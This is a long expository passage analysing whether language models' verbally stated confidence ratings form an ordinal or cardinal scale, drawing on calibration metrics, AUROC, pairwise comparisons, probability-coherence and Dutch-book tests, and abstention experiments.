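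Researchers sometimes use bins that hold equal numbers of answers instead of bins of equal width. This lowers GPT-5.2's ECE on the same data from 0.082 to 0.051, and LLaMA-4-Maverick's from 0.115 to 0.078. On the 0–20 scale, where ratings are more spread out, the two methods differ by less than 0.01. But clustered ratings also cause a problem for bins with equal numbers of answers. Ten bins for 1,000 answers hold 100 each, but GPT-5.2 gave about 408 of its MMLU answers a rating of 95. Answers with the same rating must therefore be split between bins, and the split depends on how the software sorts them.

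Giving each distinct value its own bin removes the arbitrary edges, but the rarely used values then have too few answers to estimate accuracy reliably. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC, which needs no bins, instead of ECE. But clustering produces ties, which also limit what AUROC can detect. On TruthfulQA, more than two fifths of all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer from Gemini are tied at 100.

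## Whether a higher number means greater confidence

Concluding that a model is more confident in an answer it rated 2 than in one it rated 1 requires four things:

- If the model rates the same answers again, they come out in the same order.
- If the model has to choose which of the two answers it is surer of, it picks the one it rated higher.
- Such choices are transitive, so they never go round in a circle. Only asking for them can show this, because the ratings themselves are always in a consistent order.
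- The order survives a change in the wording of the request.

None of these conditions depends on whether the model's answers are correct. A model could rank its answers the same way every time and still be bad at judging which are correct. Most of the evidence is still about whether higher-rated answers are correct more often, because researchers can check correctness but can't observe confidence directly.

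### An order on average and an order between two answers

Higher ratings can go with higher accuracy on average and still say little about two particular answers. Take a model that answers 100 questions and uses only two ratings:

| Rating | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 60 | 9 | 87% |
| 80 | 20 | 11 | 65% |

As a group, the answers rated 95 are clearly better. Now pair each of the 80 correct answers with each of the 20 wrong ones, which makes 1,600 pairs. The correct answer has the higher rating in 60 × 11 = 660 pairs. The two tie in 60 × 9 + 20 × 11 = 760 pairs, or 47.5%, and the wrong answer has the higher rating in 20 × 9 = 180 pairs, or 11.25%. Therefore

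$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{660 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 760}{1600} = 0.65.$$

If a reader picks one answer rated 95 and one rated 80 at random, there is a 31% chance that only the answer rated 95 is right and an 8% chance that only the answer rated 80 is right. In the other 61% of cases, both are right or both are wrong.

The 180 reversed pairs could occur even if the ratings were in the right order, because answers that are likely to be right are sometimes wrong. If every answer rated 95 had an 87% chance of being right, and every answer rated 80 had a 65% chance, the ratings would order those chances perfectly and AUROC would still be 0.65. In a simulation, *Calibration Is Not Enough* draws each question's chance of a correct answer evenly from 0 to 1 and uses that exact chance as the confidence, and AUROC is still only 0.83.

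In the same simulation, the confidence score depends only on the question, not on the model's answer, so a model could reach 0.83 just by recognising hard questions. Such a score would be the same for a right answer and a wrong answer to the same question.

AUROC can also hide a reversal between neighbouring ratings. Suppose the model had instead given a rating of 90 to 30 of the answers it rated 95, and that 28 of those 30 were right. Accuracy would then be 65% at 80, 93% at 90 and 82% at 95. Answers rated 95 would be right less often than answers rated 90, yet AUROC would still be 0.61. To find such reversals, researchers have to check the accuracy of the answers at each rating separately.

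### How well ratings separate right answers from wrong ones

Recent AUROC results range from barely better than chance to nearly perfect. The highest come from *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked two models to give an answer and a confidence together for 99 trivia questions from TriviaQA. DeepSeek Flash had an AUROC of 0.956 and Claude Sonnet 5 had 0.937.

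These results rest on nine wrong answers from DeepSeek and eight from Claude. If one of DeepSeek's wrong answers moved from the bottom of the ranking to the top, its AUROC would fall by 0.11. Meyer and colleagues also checked by hand every answer that the automatic grader had marked wrong, and found that four of DeepSeek's and three of Claude's were right. This check was useful because a right answer marked wrong looks like overconfidence. But they did not check the answers marked right in the same way, so they would have missed any wrong answers among those.

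In *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*, Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues (2026) tested three models on harder material: GPQA (graduate-level science), MedQA (medical licensing questions) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU). They showed each model its own reasoning, asked several times for a rating from 0 to 100, and combined the mean, minimum and spread of the ratings into one score. They used their own method to extract an answer from the reasoning, and compared the score with whether that answer was correct. The extracted answer matched the model's most frequent answer on 94% of questions, so the mismatch on the rest may lower the results a little.

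*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) reports results for five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions. The table also includes Gemma 3 4B, the small Google model used in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, before any extra training.

| Study | Model | Questions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues | DeepSeek Flash | trivia | 0.96 |
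| Meyer and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | trivia | 0.94 |
| Boubnovski Martell and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPQA, MedQA, MMLU-Pro | 0.71, 0.76, 0.65 |
| Boubnovski Martell and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPQA, MedQA, MMLU-Pro | 0.69, 0.59, 0.57 |
| Boubnovski Martell and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | GPQA, MedQA, MMLU-Pro | 0.56, 0.58, 0.53 |
| Kim and Kang | five open models | four sets, average | 0.70 |
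| *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* | Gemma 3 4B | trivia | 0.55 |

The rows don't allow a fair comparison between models, because a high AUROC is easier to reach on a set that mixes very easy and very hard questions than on a set of uniformly hard ones. Still, every result is above 0.5, so higher ratings tend to go with correct answers. The strength of this relationship depends on both the model and the task. For example, Gemini's ratings are moderately useful on GPQA and close to useless on MMLU-Pro.

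Gemma's AUROC is low because it gave nearly every answer about the same rating. It was right 57.2% of the time and put 97.7% of its answers at or near the top of the scale. If those answers had all received the same rating, AUROC could not have been higher than 0.53, even if all the remaining answers had been wrong. Small differences among the near-maximum ratings must therefore explain part of the reported 0.554.

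After the planned version of an experiment failed, an exploratory version in the same paper retrained Gemma to state a confidence based on how often its sampled answers were right. On new trivia questions, the retrained model used almost only two ratings. It was right on 22.3% of the 494 answers it rated 5% and on 77.1% of the 498 it rated 95%. AUROC rose to 0.774, but the model's accuracy fell to 49.7%.

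These real data follow the same pattern as the two-value example. When a correct answer is paired with a wrong one, the correct answer has the higher score in about 60% of pairs, the two tie in 35%, and the wrong answer has the higher score in 5%. A reader can be fairly sure that answers rated 95 are better as a group, but can't use the scores to choose between two answers that are both rated 95.

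### Rating the same answer again

A stated number is one draw from a distribution, so a single comparison can reverse the order of a model's average ratings. Suppose a model rates answer A 95 with probability 0.6 and 90 otherwise, and rates answer B 95 with probability 0.4 and 90 otherwise. The average ratings are 93 for A and 92 for B. If the model rates each answer once, A gets the higher rating 36% of the time, the two tie 48% of the time, and B gets the higher rating 16% of the time. Averaging many ratings of each answer would recover the order.

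Most of this variation disappears if the software always picks the most probable token, as it did in Kim and Kang's experiment. Each model first wrote an answer and a confidence together. Kim and Kang then supplied the same answer and had the model write only the number, which stayed the same 96.9% of the time. This agreement shows that their procedure is stable, but it doesn't show how spread out the probabilities behind each number are.

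Rewording the request changes the rating more. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked in three ways how likely it was to be correct. They used a basic request, a paraphrase with a 0–100 scale, and a request for the probability that the answer was wrong, which they subtracted from one. Compared with the basic request, the other two moved the rating by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. For 4% to 9% of answers, the rating crossed 0.8, enough to change whether software with that cutoff would accept the answer.

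Scores can shift and still be ordinal, but here AUROC changed as well. Claude's fell from 0.959 with the basic request to 0.927 and 0.909 with the others, while DeepSeek's rose from 0.920 to 0.944 with the paraphrase. The samples are again small, with 91 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so Claude's larger drop would be explained if the score of a single wrong answer rose above those of 36 right ones.

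*Calibration Is Not Enough* reports a more extreme case. It tested nine models with seven versions of the request, which differed in scale and wording. Some asked for a phrase such as "Almost certain" instead of a number. GPT-4o's confidence in one fixed answer about a children's television series ranged from 0.05 to 0.95. Part of that range may come from converting phrases into numbers, and the case is meant as an illustration, not as an average result. Across the study, though, stated confidence was more sensitive to wording than any of the four other confidence measures. Larger models were steadier than small ones.

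The low rank correlations that Ghosh and colleagues found between formats are still the strongest evidence that a higher number does not always mean greater confidence. However, the models they tested had at most 7 billion parameters, and 13,121 of the 15,000 numerical ratings were 90 or higher.

### Rating different answers to the same question

If a model's ratings only tracked how hard a question is, right and wrong answers to the same question would get the same rating. Kim and Kang tested this by having a model rate the dataset's reference answer to a question and, separately, a wrong answer that another model had given. They did not tell the model where either answer came from.

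The right answer got a higher rating in 32% of pairs, the same rating in 46% and a lower one in 22%. Counting ties as half, this gives an AUROC of 0.55, compared with 0.70 when the models rated their own answers to different questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the right answer was rated only 0.056 higher on average. The models did give absurd answers low ratings, averaging 0.18 when the supplied answer belonged to a different question.

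This comparison is hard because it needs a wrong answer from another model, so it mostly uses difficult questions, on which the rating model's own accuracy was 23.6%. A model that doesn't know the answer can't be expected to recognise it reliably. The effect of spelling is harder to excuse. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer, and on average the models rated the reference form 0.114 higher than the first alternative. On the same dataset, they rated the reference form only 0.074 higher than a wrong answer. When Kim and Kang used the alternative form as the right answer, the wrong answers were rated 0.019 higher.

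A defender of the ratings could reply that an unusual form is more likely to be a mistake, or to be marked as one. When the models were right, their own answer matched the reference form in 77% of cases and the alternative in only 18%. So the ratings may partly measure how closely an answer resembles what the model would have written. This would explain why the models' own wrong answers got about the same rating as the right answers to the same questions. Such a measure would be a poor way to check answers from elsewhere, but it would still be useful for sorting a model's own answers, because models tend to be right more often on questions where they are very likely to give one particular answer.

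### Comparing ratings with token probabilities

Another way to test the order is to compare the model's stated confidence with the probabilities it assigns to its answers. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for 30 models on eight classification tasks, comparing each confidence rating, from 0 to 10, with the probability of the chosen answer among the allowed options.

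When they averaged both measures over each combination of model, task and prompt, the correlation between the averages was 0.48. Within a combination, the correlation across individual answers averaged only 0.135. This second correlation is the relevant one for deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

Even the correlation of 0.48 overstates how closely ratings and token probabilities are related. The correlation was 0.26 among base models and about zero among instruction-tuned models. The pooled figure is higher than both because instruction-tuned models tend to have higher ratings and higher token probabilities than base models.

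Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a "lossy channel". If many different internal states lead to a 9, the number can't preserve the differences between them. Consistent with this, ratings correlated better with token probability in models whose ratings were more spread out. Giving the models example ratings that were all the same narrowed the spread and weakened the correlation. Adding criticism, approval or irrelevant text to the prompt raised the ratings but weakened their correlation with token probability.

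A low correlation with token probability is a problem for the ratings only if token probability is itself a good measure, and Kim and Kang show that it can vary widely with the prompt. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and computed the average probability of the answer's tokens after different prompts, using a geometric mean to avoid penalizing long answers. The average score was 0.149 after the question alone and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally asked for a best guess and its probability.

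The prompt also changed which measure had the higher AUROC, even though the answers were exactly the same. The token score's AUROC rose from 0.568 after the bare question to 0.757 after the original prompt, while that of the stated confidence was 0.702 throughout. Most of the change came from the instruction to give a short guess, not from the request for a probability. Zhang and colleagues restricted answers to a fixed set of options, which should reduce this problem, and in Kim and Kang's multiple-choice test the effect was small for four of five models.

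Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 nano answer each question 16 times. Taking the most common answer gave 73.1% accuracy, and weighting each vote by its 0–10 confidence rating gave 78.3%. Adding ratings, like averaging them, requires more than their order, though Zhang and colleagues present the weighted vote as a use of that order. Squaring the ratings keeps their order but can change which answer wins. Two votes rated 5 beat one vote rated 9 by 10 to 9, but lose by 50 to 81 after squaring. Part of the gain may also come from the request for confidence, which was absent from the simple vote and could have changed the answers.

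### Asking the model which answer it is surer of

A researcher who only needs to rank a model's answers by confidence can ask the model to compare them directly. *Language Models Prefer What They Know* (Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang, 2025) calls this relative confidence estimation. The model first answers every question in a set. The researchers then pair each question with several others chosen at random, show the model both questions with its answers, and ask which question it is more confident it answered correctly.

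The choices work like the results of a tournament in which the questions are the players. One way to turn them into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives question $i$ a strength $s_i$ and assumes that

$$\Pr(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}.$$

A question with strength 3 should be chosen over one with strength 1 three times in four. This is the same formula that failed for the child choosing ice cream. The software finds the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. When choices form a cycle, no strengths fit them exactly, but the software still returns the ones that fit best.

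Elo ratings, known from chess, update the scores one match at a time. Every question starts at 1,000, and the predicted chance of a win is

$$\Pr(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/K}}.$$

If $i$ wins, its rating rises by $K$ times the chance it had of losing, and $j$'s rating falls by the same amount, so an upset changes the ratings more than an expected win does. Setting $s_i = 10^{r_i/K}$ turns one formula into the other, so the two methods use the same model of the choices but fit it differently. Shrivastava and colleagues also used TrueSkill, which tracks how uncertain each score is.

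They tested five models from 2023 and 2024 on 14 multiple-choice datasets, with 250 questions from each. Their main measure takes the accuracy on the most confident fraction of answers and averages it over all fractions from 0 to 1. Random ratings would get a score equal to the model's overall accuracy. In the example above of 100 answers rated 95 or 80, random ratings would score 0.80, the two ratings score 0.86, and a perfect ordering would score 0.98. The table shows how many points relative confidence gained over a single stated rating from 0 to 1, and over a method that samples several answers and ratings and combines them.

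| Model | Gain over one rating | Gain over combined samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.1 | −0.1 |

These gains are from whichever of the three scoring methods worked best for each model, but the choice made little difference for Llama and GPT-4o, whose results with all three were within half a point of each other. The gains varied by task. Llama improved over a single rating on every science and mathematics dataset, while combined samples did better on the commonsense questions.

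When GPT-4o judged which question was harder without seeing its answers, its score fell from 87.2 to 81.9, below the 84.0 it got from single ratings. So its comparisons drew on the answers as well as the difficulty of the questions. This result is more encouraging than those from supplied answers, though it comes from a larger model judging its own work. Asking GPT-4o to reason before choosing did not improve on the original 87.2 (it scored 86.8).

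The gains show that models can make distinctions their ratings leave out. But the gains don't show that a model's choices agree with its ratings, because all the extra information could come from pairs with tied ratings. A direct test would count how often the model chooses the higher-rated answer when the two ratings differ.

The method also has drawbacks. The choices are noisy and sometimes circular, and the prompt does not allow ties, so a model that is equally confident in two answers still has to pick one. Each question takes 5 to 15 comparisons. Llama's advantage over combined samples kept growing up to 15 comparisons, but GPT-4o's stopped growing at 10.

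The resulting scores are also not a cardinal measure, despite their decimal places. If a model always chooses A over B, a larger ratio of A's strength to B's always fits those choices better, so the choices alone can't determine the ratio. Shrivastava and colleagues add a penalty for extreme strengths, and in that case the penalty sets how far apart A and B are. They then rescale the scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Adding an easier question to the set could therefore lower the other scores without any change in the model's confidence.

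### Comparing numbers across prompts, tasks and models

A higher stated rating in one setting often doesn't indicate more confidence than a lower one in another, even though stated ratings don't depend on the other questions in this way. In the trivia study, DeepSeek's ratings averaged within three points of its 90.9% accuracy when it gave them with its answers, but 77.6% when it rated the same answers in a separate request. A 78 given separately could therefore reflect as much confidence as an 88 given with the answer.

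The gap between confidence and accuracy varies more across tasks. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, the models' average confidence was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, a science test with four options, the same models got 71% to 90% of answers right under ordinary prompts, so their average confidence couldn't have been more than 30 points too high. A confidence score of 95 is therefore clearly not the same evidence of a correct answer on both tests.

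A model that states higher confidence than another can be less accurate. Adding each model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro to its calibration error gives its approximate average confidence. By this estimate, Gemma-3-4B had an average confidence of about 94 and was right 16% of the time, while Phi-4-mini had an average confidence of about 90 and was right 29% of the time. Anyone who chose between their answers by stated confidence would tend to choose the less accurate model.

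Karmakar and Chatterjee also asked models to state their confidence as a percentage instead of a decimal. All five models remained overconfident on MMLU-Pro, and for four of them the gap between confidence and accuracy changed by less than 10 points. Some comparisons are impossible because the model gives no readable number. With one version of the task prompt, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence for only 0.2% of film-review sentences, although it usually gave one with the other versions.

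## Whether differences and ratios between the numbers mean anything

Even if a model's ratings put its answers in a reliable order, that order doesn't tell a reader how much more confident the model is in one answer than in another. The case against a cardinal reading has four premises:

1. A ratio requires a true zero, meaning a number that stands for none of the thing at all.
2. A ratio also requires a constant unit, so that a point stands for the same amount anywhere on the scale.
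3. A difference requires only the constant unit, but equal steps must match equal changes in something other than the numerals.
4. A prompt that labels only the two ends of the scale supplies neither the zero nor the unit.

The first three follow from the definitions of interval and ratio scales. The fourth is easiest to see with a four-option multiple-choice question and a scale where 0 means "no confidence" and 100 means "absolute certainty". "No confidence" could describe a blind guess, which is right 25% of the time, or an answer that is certainly wrong. Suppose one answer has a 50% chance of being right and another has a 75% chance. The second chance is 1.5 times the first when measured from zero, but twice the first when measured from the guessing rate, because the two chances are 25 and 50 points above that rate.

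Labels at the ends of a scale don't determine the spacing between its numbers either. For an answer with a chance $q$ of being right, a model could write $100q$ or $100q^2$, and both rules would fit the end labels. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would get 50 under the first rule and 25 under the second. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* avoids this problem by giving every label its own probability range.

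The argument shows only that the wording of an ordinary request doesn't create a cardinal scale. A model could still have learned to space its numbers regularly from text in which people use percentages to state probabilities.

### Asking for a probability

Asking for the probability that the answer is correct supplies the missing zero and unit. Zero means that the answer cannot be right, and each additional 0.01 means one more right answer in a hundred.

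Training can also give a model a reason to use the numbers this way. *ConfTuner* (2025) trains models with a version of the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the result. If the true chance is $q$ and the model writes $p$, the average penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

Only the first term depends on what the model writes, and it is smallest when $p = q$. A model that is right two thirds of the time should therefore write 67. Under most rules that reward a correct order, no single number would be best.

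So premise 4 fails for a request that clearly asks for a probability. But the request determines only what the number is supposed to mean, and the model's reply may not follow it. Researchers have tested whether it does by checking whether stated probabilities are consistent with each other and whether models act on them.

### Why true probabilities leave "how much more confident" open

Even a perfect probability doesn't settle how much more confident a model is in one answer than in another. The difference between two probabilities is one possible measure. Another is the difference in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability $p$ are

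$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Log-odds are useful for measuring evidence because evidence of a given strength adds the same amount to them whatever the starting point. By Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds $p/(1-p)$ by how likely the evidence is if the answer is right, divided by how likely it is if the answer is wrong. Taking the logarithm turns this multiplication into addition.

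| Change | Difference in probability | Difference in log-odds | Odds multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 2.0 |
| 0.33 to 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.71 | 2.0 |
| 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 1.5 |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 0.09 | 2.40 | 11 |

A rise from 0.5 to 0.6 and a rise from 0.9 to 0.99 are almost the same size in probability, but the second is about six times as large in log-odds. The appropriate measure depends on the purpose. A ticket that pays $1 if the answer is right gains 10 cents in value from the first rise and 9 cents from the second. But the second rise also cuts the chance of an error from one in ten to one in a hundred, which matters more to someone who must avoid mistakes.

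Ratios also depend on the scale. An answer with a probability of 0.2 is twice as likely to be right as one with 0.1, but its odds are 2.25 times as high. On the log-odds scale, zero corresponds to a probability of 0.5, and being "twice as confident" as 0.9 would mean doubling its log-odds, which gives a probability of about 0.988. If the numbers are true probabilities, a reader can say "twice as likely to be right", but "twice as confident" has no fixed meaning. The same is true of the probabilities people state.

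### Whether stated probabilities add up

Probabilities of related events must follow certain rules, and researchers can check whether a model's stated probabilities follow them without knowing which events will happen. Most of these tests look at the probability of a claim or a future event, and only some look at a model's confidence in its own answer.

The simplest rule is that the probabilities of a claim and its negation sum to 1. Li, He and Li (2026) tested this in *Beyond Calibration* on 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of them correct. In separate requests, they asked for the probability that a given label was correct and the probability that it was not. The sum of the two probabilities that Qwen3.8-27B wrote differed from 1 by 0.122 on average. In 57 of 480 pairs, both probabilities were on the same side of 0.5, so the model rated both a statement and its negation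 likely, or both unlikely.

Most of the other pairs added up to nearly 1, but this was easy to achieve because the model reused a few numbers. Its 960 answers took only eight distinct values, and 70% of them were either 0.95 or 0.05. A model that writes 0.95 for "yes" and 0.05 for "no" passes the test whenever its yes-or-no answers are consistent, even if the numbers carry no other information.

Passing the negation test also doesn't establish the spacing of the numbers. Imagine a model that doubles the log-odds of every true probability, which amounts to writing

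$$g(p) = \frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2}.$$

Suppose a model writes 0.94 for a probability of 0.8 and 0.06 for a probability of 0.2. These numbers still sum to 1. But if the same distortion makes it write 0.2 instead of one third for each of three equally likely outcomes, the total is only 0.6. Tests with three or more outcomes can therefore catch distortions that a test with two outcomes misses.

Li and colleagues found such a difference in Jev, a model TypeSafe built to return probabilities instead of text. The sum of Jev's probabilities for a claim and its negation differed from 1 by only 0.064 on average. When they asked about the three labels separately, however, Jev's probabilities summed to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 for 159 of the 160 items. They did not test paraphrases of the questions, so part of each deviation from 1 may come from sensitivity to wording.

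The sums can be much further off when a model rates its own answers. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026), a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters answered each of 1,500 factual questions 16 times and stated its confidence in each answer. At most one of several different answers to a question can be right, so the confidences in them should sum to no more than 1. The sums differed from 1 by 5.055 on average. No sum can be below 0, so most of that gap must come from sums far above 1. The model often stated near-certainty in several answers that ruled each other out.

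The same model did much better on a rule about two-step questions. To answer such a question, a model must get both steps right, so its confidence in the full answer should not exceed its confidence in the second step when the prompt supplies the first. The stated numbers broke this rule only 4.9% of the time, but the model almost always wrote values close to 1, and numbers that are all 1 satisfy the rule automatically. Matta and colleagues also report a 31% violation rate, but they calculated it from how often sampled answers agreed, so it isn't direct evidence about stated numbers.

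GPT-5 also followed some rules of probability more closely than others. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) asked it for 78 probabilities about the 2020 US presidential election, such as the chance that Biden would win Ohio, or both Ohio and Missouri. They repeated this 553 times, each time giving the model the age, gender, education and home state of a person who had answered the same questions. The model's probabilities that Biden and Trump would win a given state should add up to 1, and their sum differed from 1 by an average of 0.00004, compared with 0.248 for the people. But 18.8% of GPT-5's probabilities for two events together were higher than its probability for at least one of the events alone, which violates the rules of probability, compared with 58.5% of people's.

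GPT-5 could see its seven most recent answers, which makes the near-perfect sums less impressive. The six questions about single states came first, so when it rated Trump's chance in Ohio after Biden's, it could still see its earlier answer and subtract it from 1. Its probabilities for the four possible results in a pair of states also summed to within about 0.001 of 1. That is harder to explain by subtraction, because there were 72 questions about combinations and GPT-5 could see only its last seven answers.

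These results are compatible because the four probabilities for a pair of states can be consistent with one another and still conflict with the single-state probabilities the model gave earlier. The 18.8% also includes violations of any size, so it doesn't show how large the errors were.

### Betting against a model's forecasts

Treating stated probabilities as betting prices makes it possible to check many rules of probability at once. If the prices break those rules, someone can combine bets into a Dutch book, a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) used this method in *Dutch Books for Language Models* to test forecasts of daily stock returns, which they divided into ranges.

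In one example, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 for two ranges that don't overlap, but 0.8167 for a return in either of them. The first two sum to only 0.7833. Someone who buys a third of a bet on each range and sells a third of a bet on the combined range gains

$$\frac{0.8167 - 0.4000 - 0.3833}{3} \approx 0.011$$

whatever the stock does. Both sides of the trade pay out the same amount, so only the difference in price remains.

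The largest guaranteed profit per unit staked also measures how far the stated probabilities are from being consistent. To make the whole set consistent, at least one probability must change by that amount, and none needs to change by more. Across 15 models, the average ranged from 0.002 (about a fifth of a percentage point) for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 (about 20 points) for Mistral Small 3.2.

Irrelevant remarks, such as the requester's optimism about the stock or a mention of a phone battery at 70%, made GPT-OSS-120B's numbers less consistent, in some cases by a factor of ten. Asking about all 14 events in one request reduced the inconsistency almost to zero. The model can therefore produce a consistent set of numbers when the related events are presented together, but that doesn't mean it has a consistent set to draw on when they are presented one at a time.

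More consistent models were somewhat more accurate, but consistency doesn't require knowledge. As Andrews and Sarkar note, a forecaster who gives probability 1 to a single absurd outcome is perfectly consistent. In the test by Li and colleagues, a model could also satisfy all the rules by writing one third for every label and two thirds for every negation.

The best evidence that models can use numbers cardinally comes from a test that involves multiplication. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven recent models short sets of records and asked for several related probabilities in separate requests. In one item, news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and one of them may be careful or careless. The probability of closure must equal the average of its probabilities in those two cases, weighted by how likely each case is. With the correct values, that is

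$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 \approx 0.307.$$

Numbers that were only in the right order would usually fail this test. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the values implied by its other answers by 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's differed by 1.9 points. Other models were less consistent, and Claude Haiku 5.5 was the least consistent.

The models' consistency depends heavily on whether the records supply the numbers. All seven models were nearly consistent on simpler items that gave every rate, which made the problems calculations. The hardest items replaced rates with words such as "usually" and asked about several linked claims. On those items, the average gap ranged from 0.16 in log-odds for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.80 for Haiku, which is about the distance between 40% and 60%.

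Some gaps persisted when the questions were reworded, while others turned out to be noise. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but Potash found clear evidence of a lasting inconsistency only in Gemini. Averaging the answers to several requests would therefore help more with GLM than with Gemini.

These results show that the best models can state probabilities with a meaningful zero and unit when the prompt gives them rates to calculate from. A trivia question includes no such rates, so even a model that calculates well may have no reliable way to work out its chance of being right.

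### Percentages in the prompt

A different kind of test is to put the percentage in the prompt and observe how the model's behaviour changes. In *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*, Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o mini for an interval containing a numerical answer with 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 95% confidence. A higher percentage calls for a wider interval. If uncertainty followed a normal distribution, for example, a 95% interval would be about 2.3 times as wide as a 60% interval.

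The interval widths hardly changed with the requested percentage, and the correlation between the two was between −0.01 and 0.01. That correlation alone would be weak evidence, because some answers ran into the trillions, and differences in scale between questions could hide a consistent widening within each question. But the share of intervals that contained the answer also hardly changed. For GPT-4o mini on MMLU questions, the share was 68.9% when 60% was requested and 67.1% when 95% was requested.

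The widths did vary with how much the models knew, so the failure was in connecting that uncertainty to the requested percentage, which a cardinal use of the number would require. Bahaj and colleagues tested only these two older models, and their result concerns a percentage given to the model as an instruction. A model could fail this test and still give meaningful confidence ratings of its own.

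Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, gave models prompts of the form "I am 80% confident that X. Am I 80% confident that X?", using six percentages from 0 to 100. The right answer is always "yes", even if X is false. The five largest models were at least 73% accurate, and usually more than 90%, at every stated confidence up to 80%. When the stated confidence was 100%, their accuracy on false claims fell by 18% to 48%, while their accuracy on true claims hardly changed.

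A model that interpreted the percentages correctly would answer "yes" at every level, so the steady results below 100 don't show how finely the models distinguish between those percentages. The drop at 100 does suggest that the models treat a claim of complete certainty differently. Nguyen and Salim attribute the errors to models checking whether X is true instead of whether the user believes it, and "100% confident" may prompt that check more often. They did not test any value between 80 and 100, so the change may begin before 100.

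### Whether decisions follow the stated number

If a stated confidence is a probability, it should determine when a model takes a risk. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $\lambda$ points and abstaining earns 0. A model with confidence $c$ should answer when

$$c - \lambda(1-c) \geq 0, \quad\text{or}\quad c \geq \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0 to 100. The confidence threshold for answering rather than passing is 0.5 for a penalty of 1, about 0.91 for a penalty of 10 and about 0.99 for a penalty of 100. Ghosh and colleagues used the same rule with a single penalty of 2.

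The models almost never abstained, even at the highest penalties. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the ten models' decisions matched the rule between 12% and 62% of the time when the penalty was 10 or more. Telling them to use their confidence to decide made little difference. As the penalty rose, their stated confidence stayed about the same, which is correct because a penalty doesn't change the chance that an answer is right.

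Wang and colleagues then applied the rule to the stated numbers, overriding the models' decisions. This improved every model's average score, which they scaled to the size of the penalty. For example, GPT-5-nano's score rose from −0.69 to −0.004, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from −0.52 to −0.17.

The stated numbers were therefore a better guide than the models' own choices, but they still failed as probabilities. Abstaining on every question would have scored 0, better than all ten results. With true probabilities, the rule would call for an answer only when the average gain was at least zero, so it could not lose points in the long run. The losses show that the models' high ratings were too high for this exam. The models' failure to abstain is weaker evidence about the numbers, since a model could have well-founded confidence and still answer every question out of habit.

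Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested four models that answer without extended reasoning. The models' stated confidence was a much better predictor of whether they would later stand by an answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right. Four reasoning models showed the same pattern on four sets of questions.

Both findings can be true. A model may abstain mostly on the questions it rates lowest, yet not abstain more often when the penalty for mistakes rises. The order of the ratings is enough to predict which answers the model will keep, but choosing correctly whether to answer at a given penalty requires their values.

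Letting a model decide how much to risk would test the gaps between ratings more directly, but neither study did this. At even odds, for example, a bettor whose probability of winning is $p$ makes a bankroll grow fastest in the long run by staking a fraction $2p - 1$ of it. A model should then stake 20% at a confidence of 0.6 and 60% at 0.8. Such a test would show whether a 20-point difference in stated confidence changes the stake as much as a 20-point difference in probability should.

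### How models represent the size of numbers

Some researchers have studied how models space numbers in their internal representations. The spacing might be even, so that 10 is as far from 20 as 80 is from 90, or compressed, as on a logarithmic scale, so that 10 is as far from 20 as 40 is from 80. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports a compressed pattern and compares it to how people perceive quantities.

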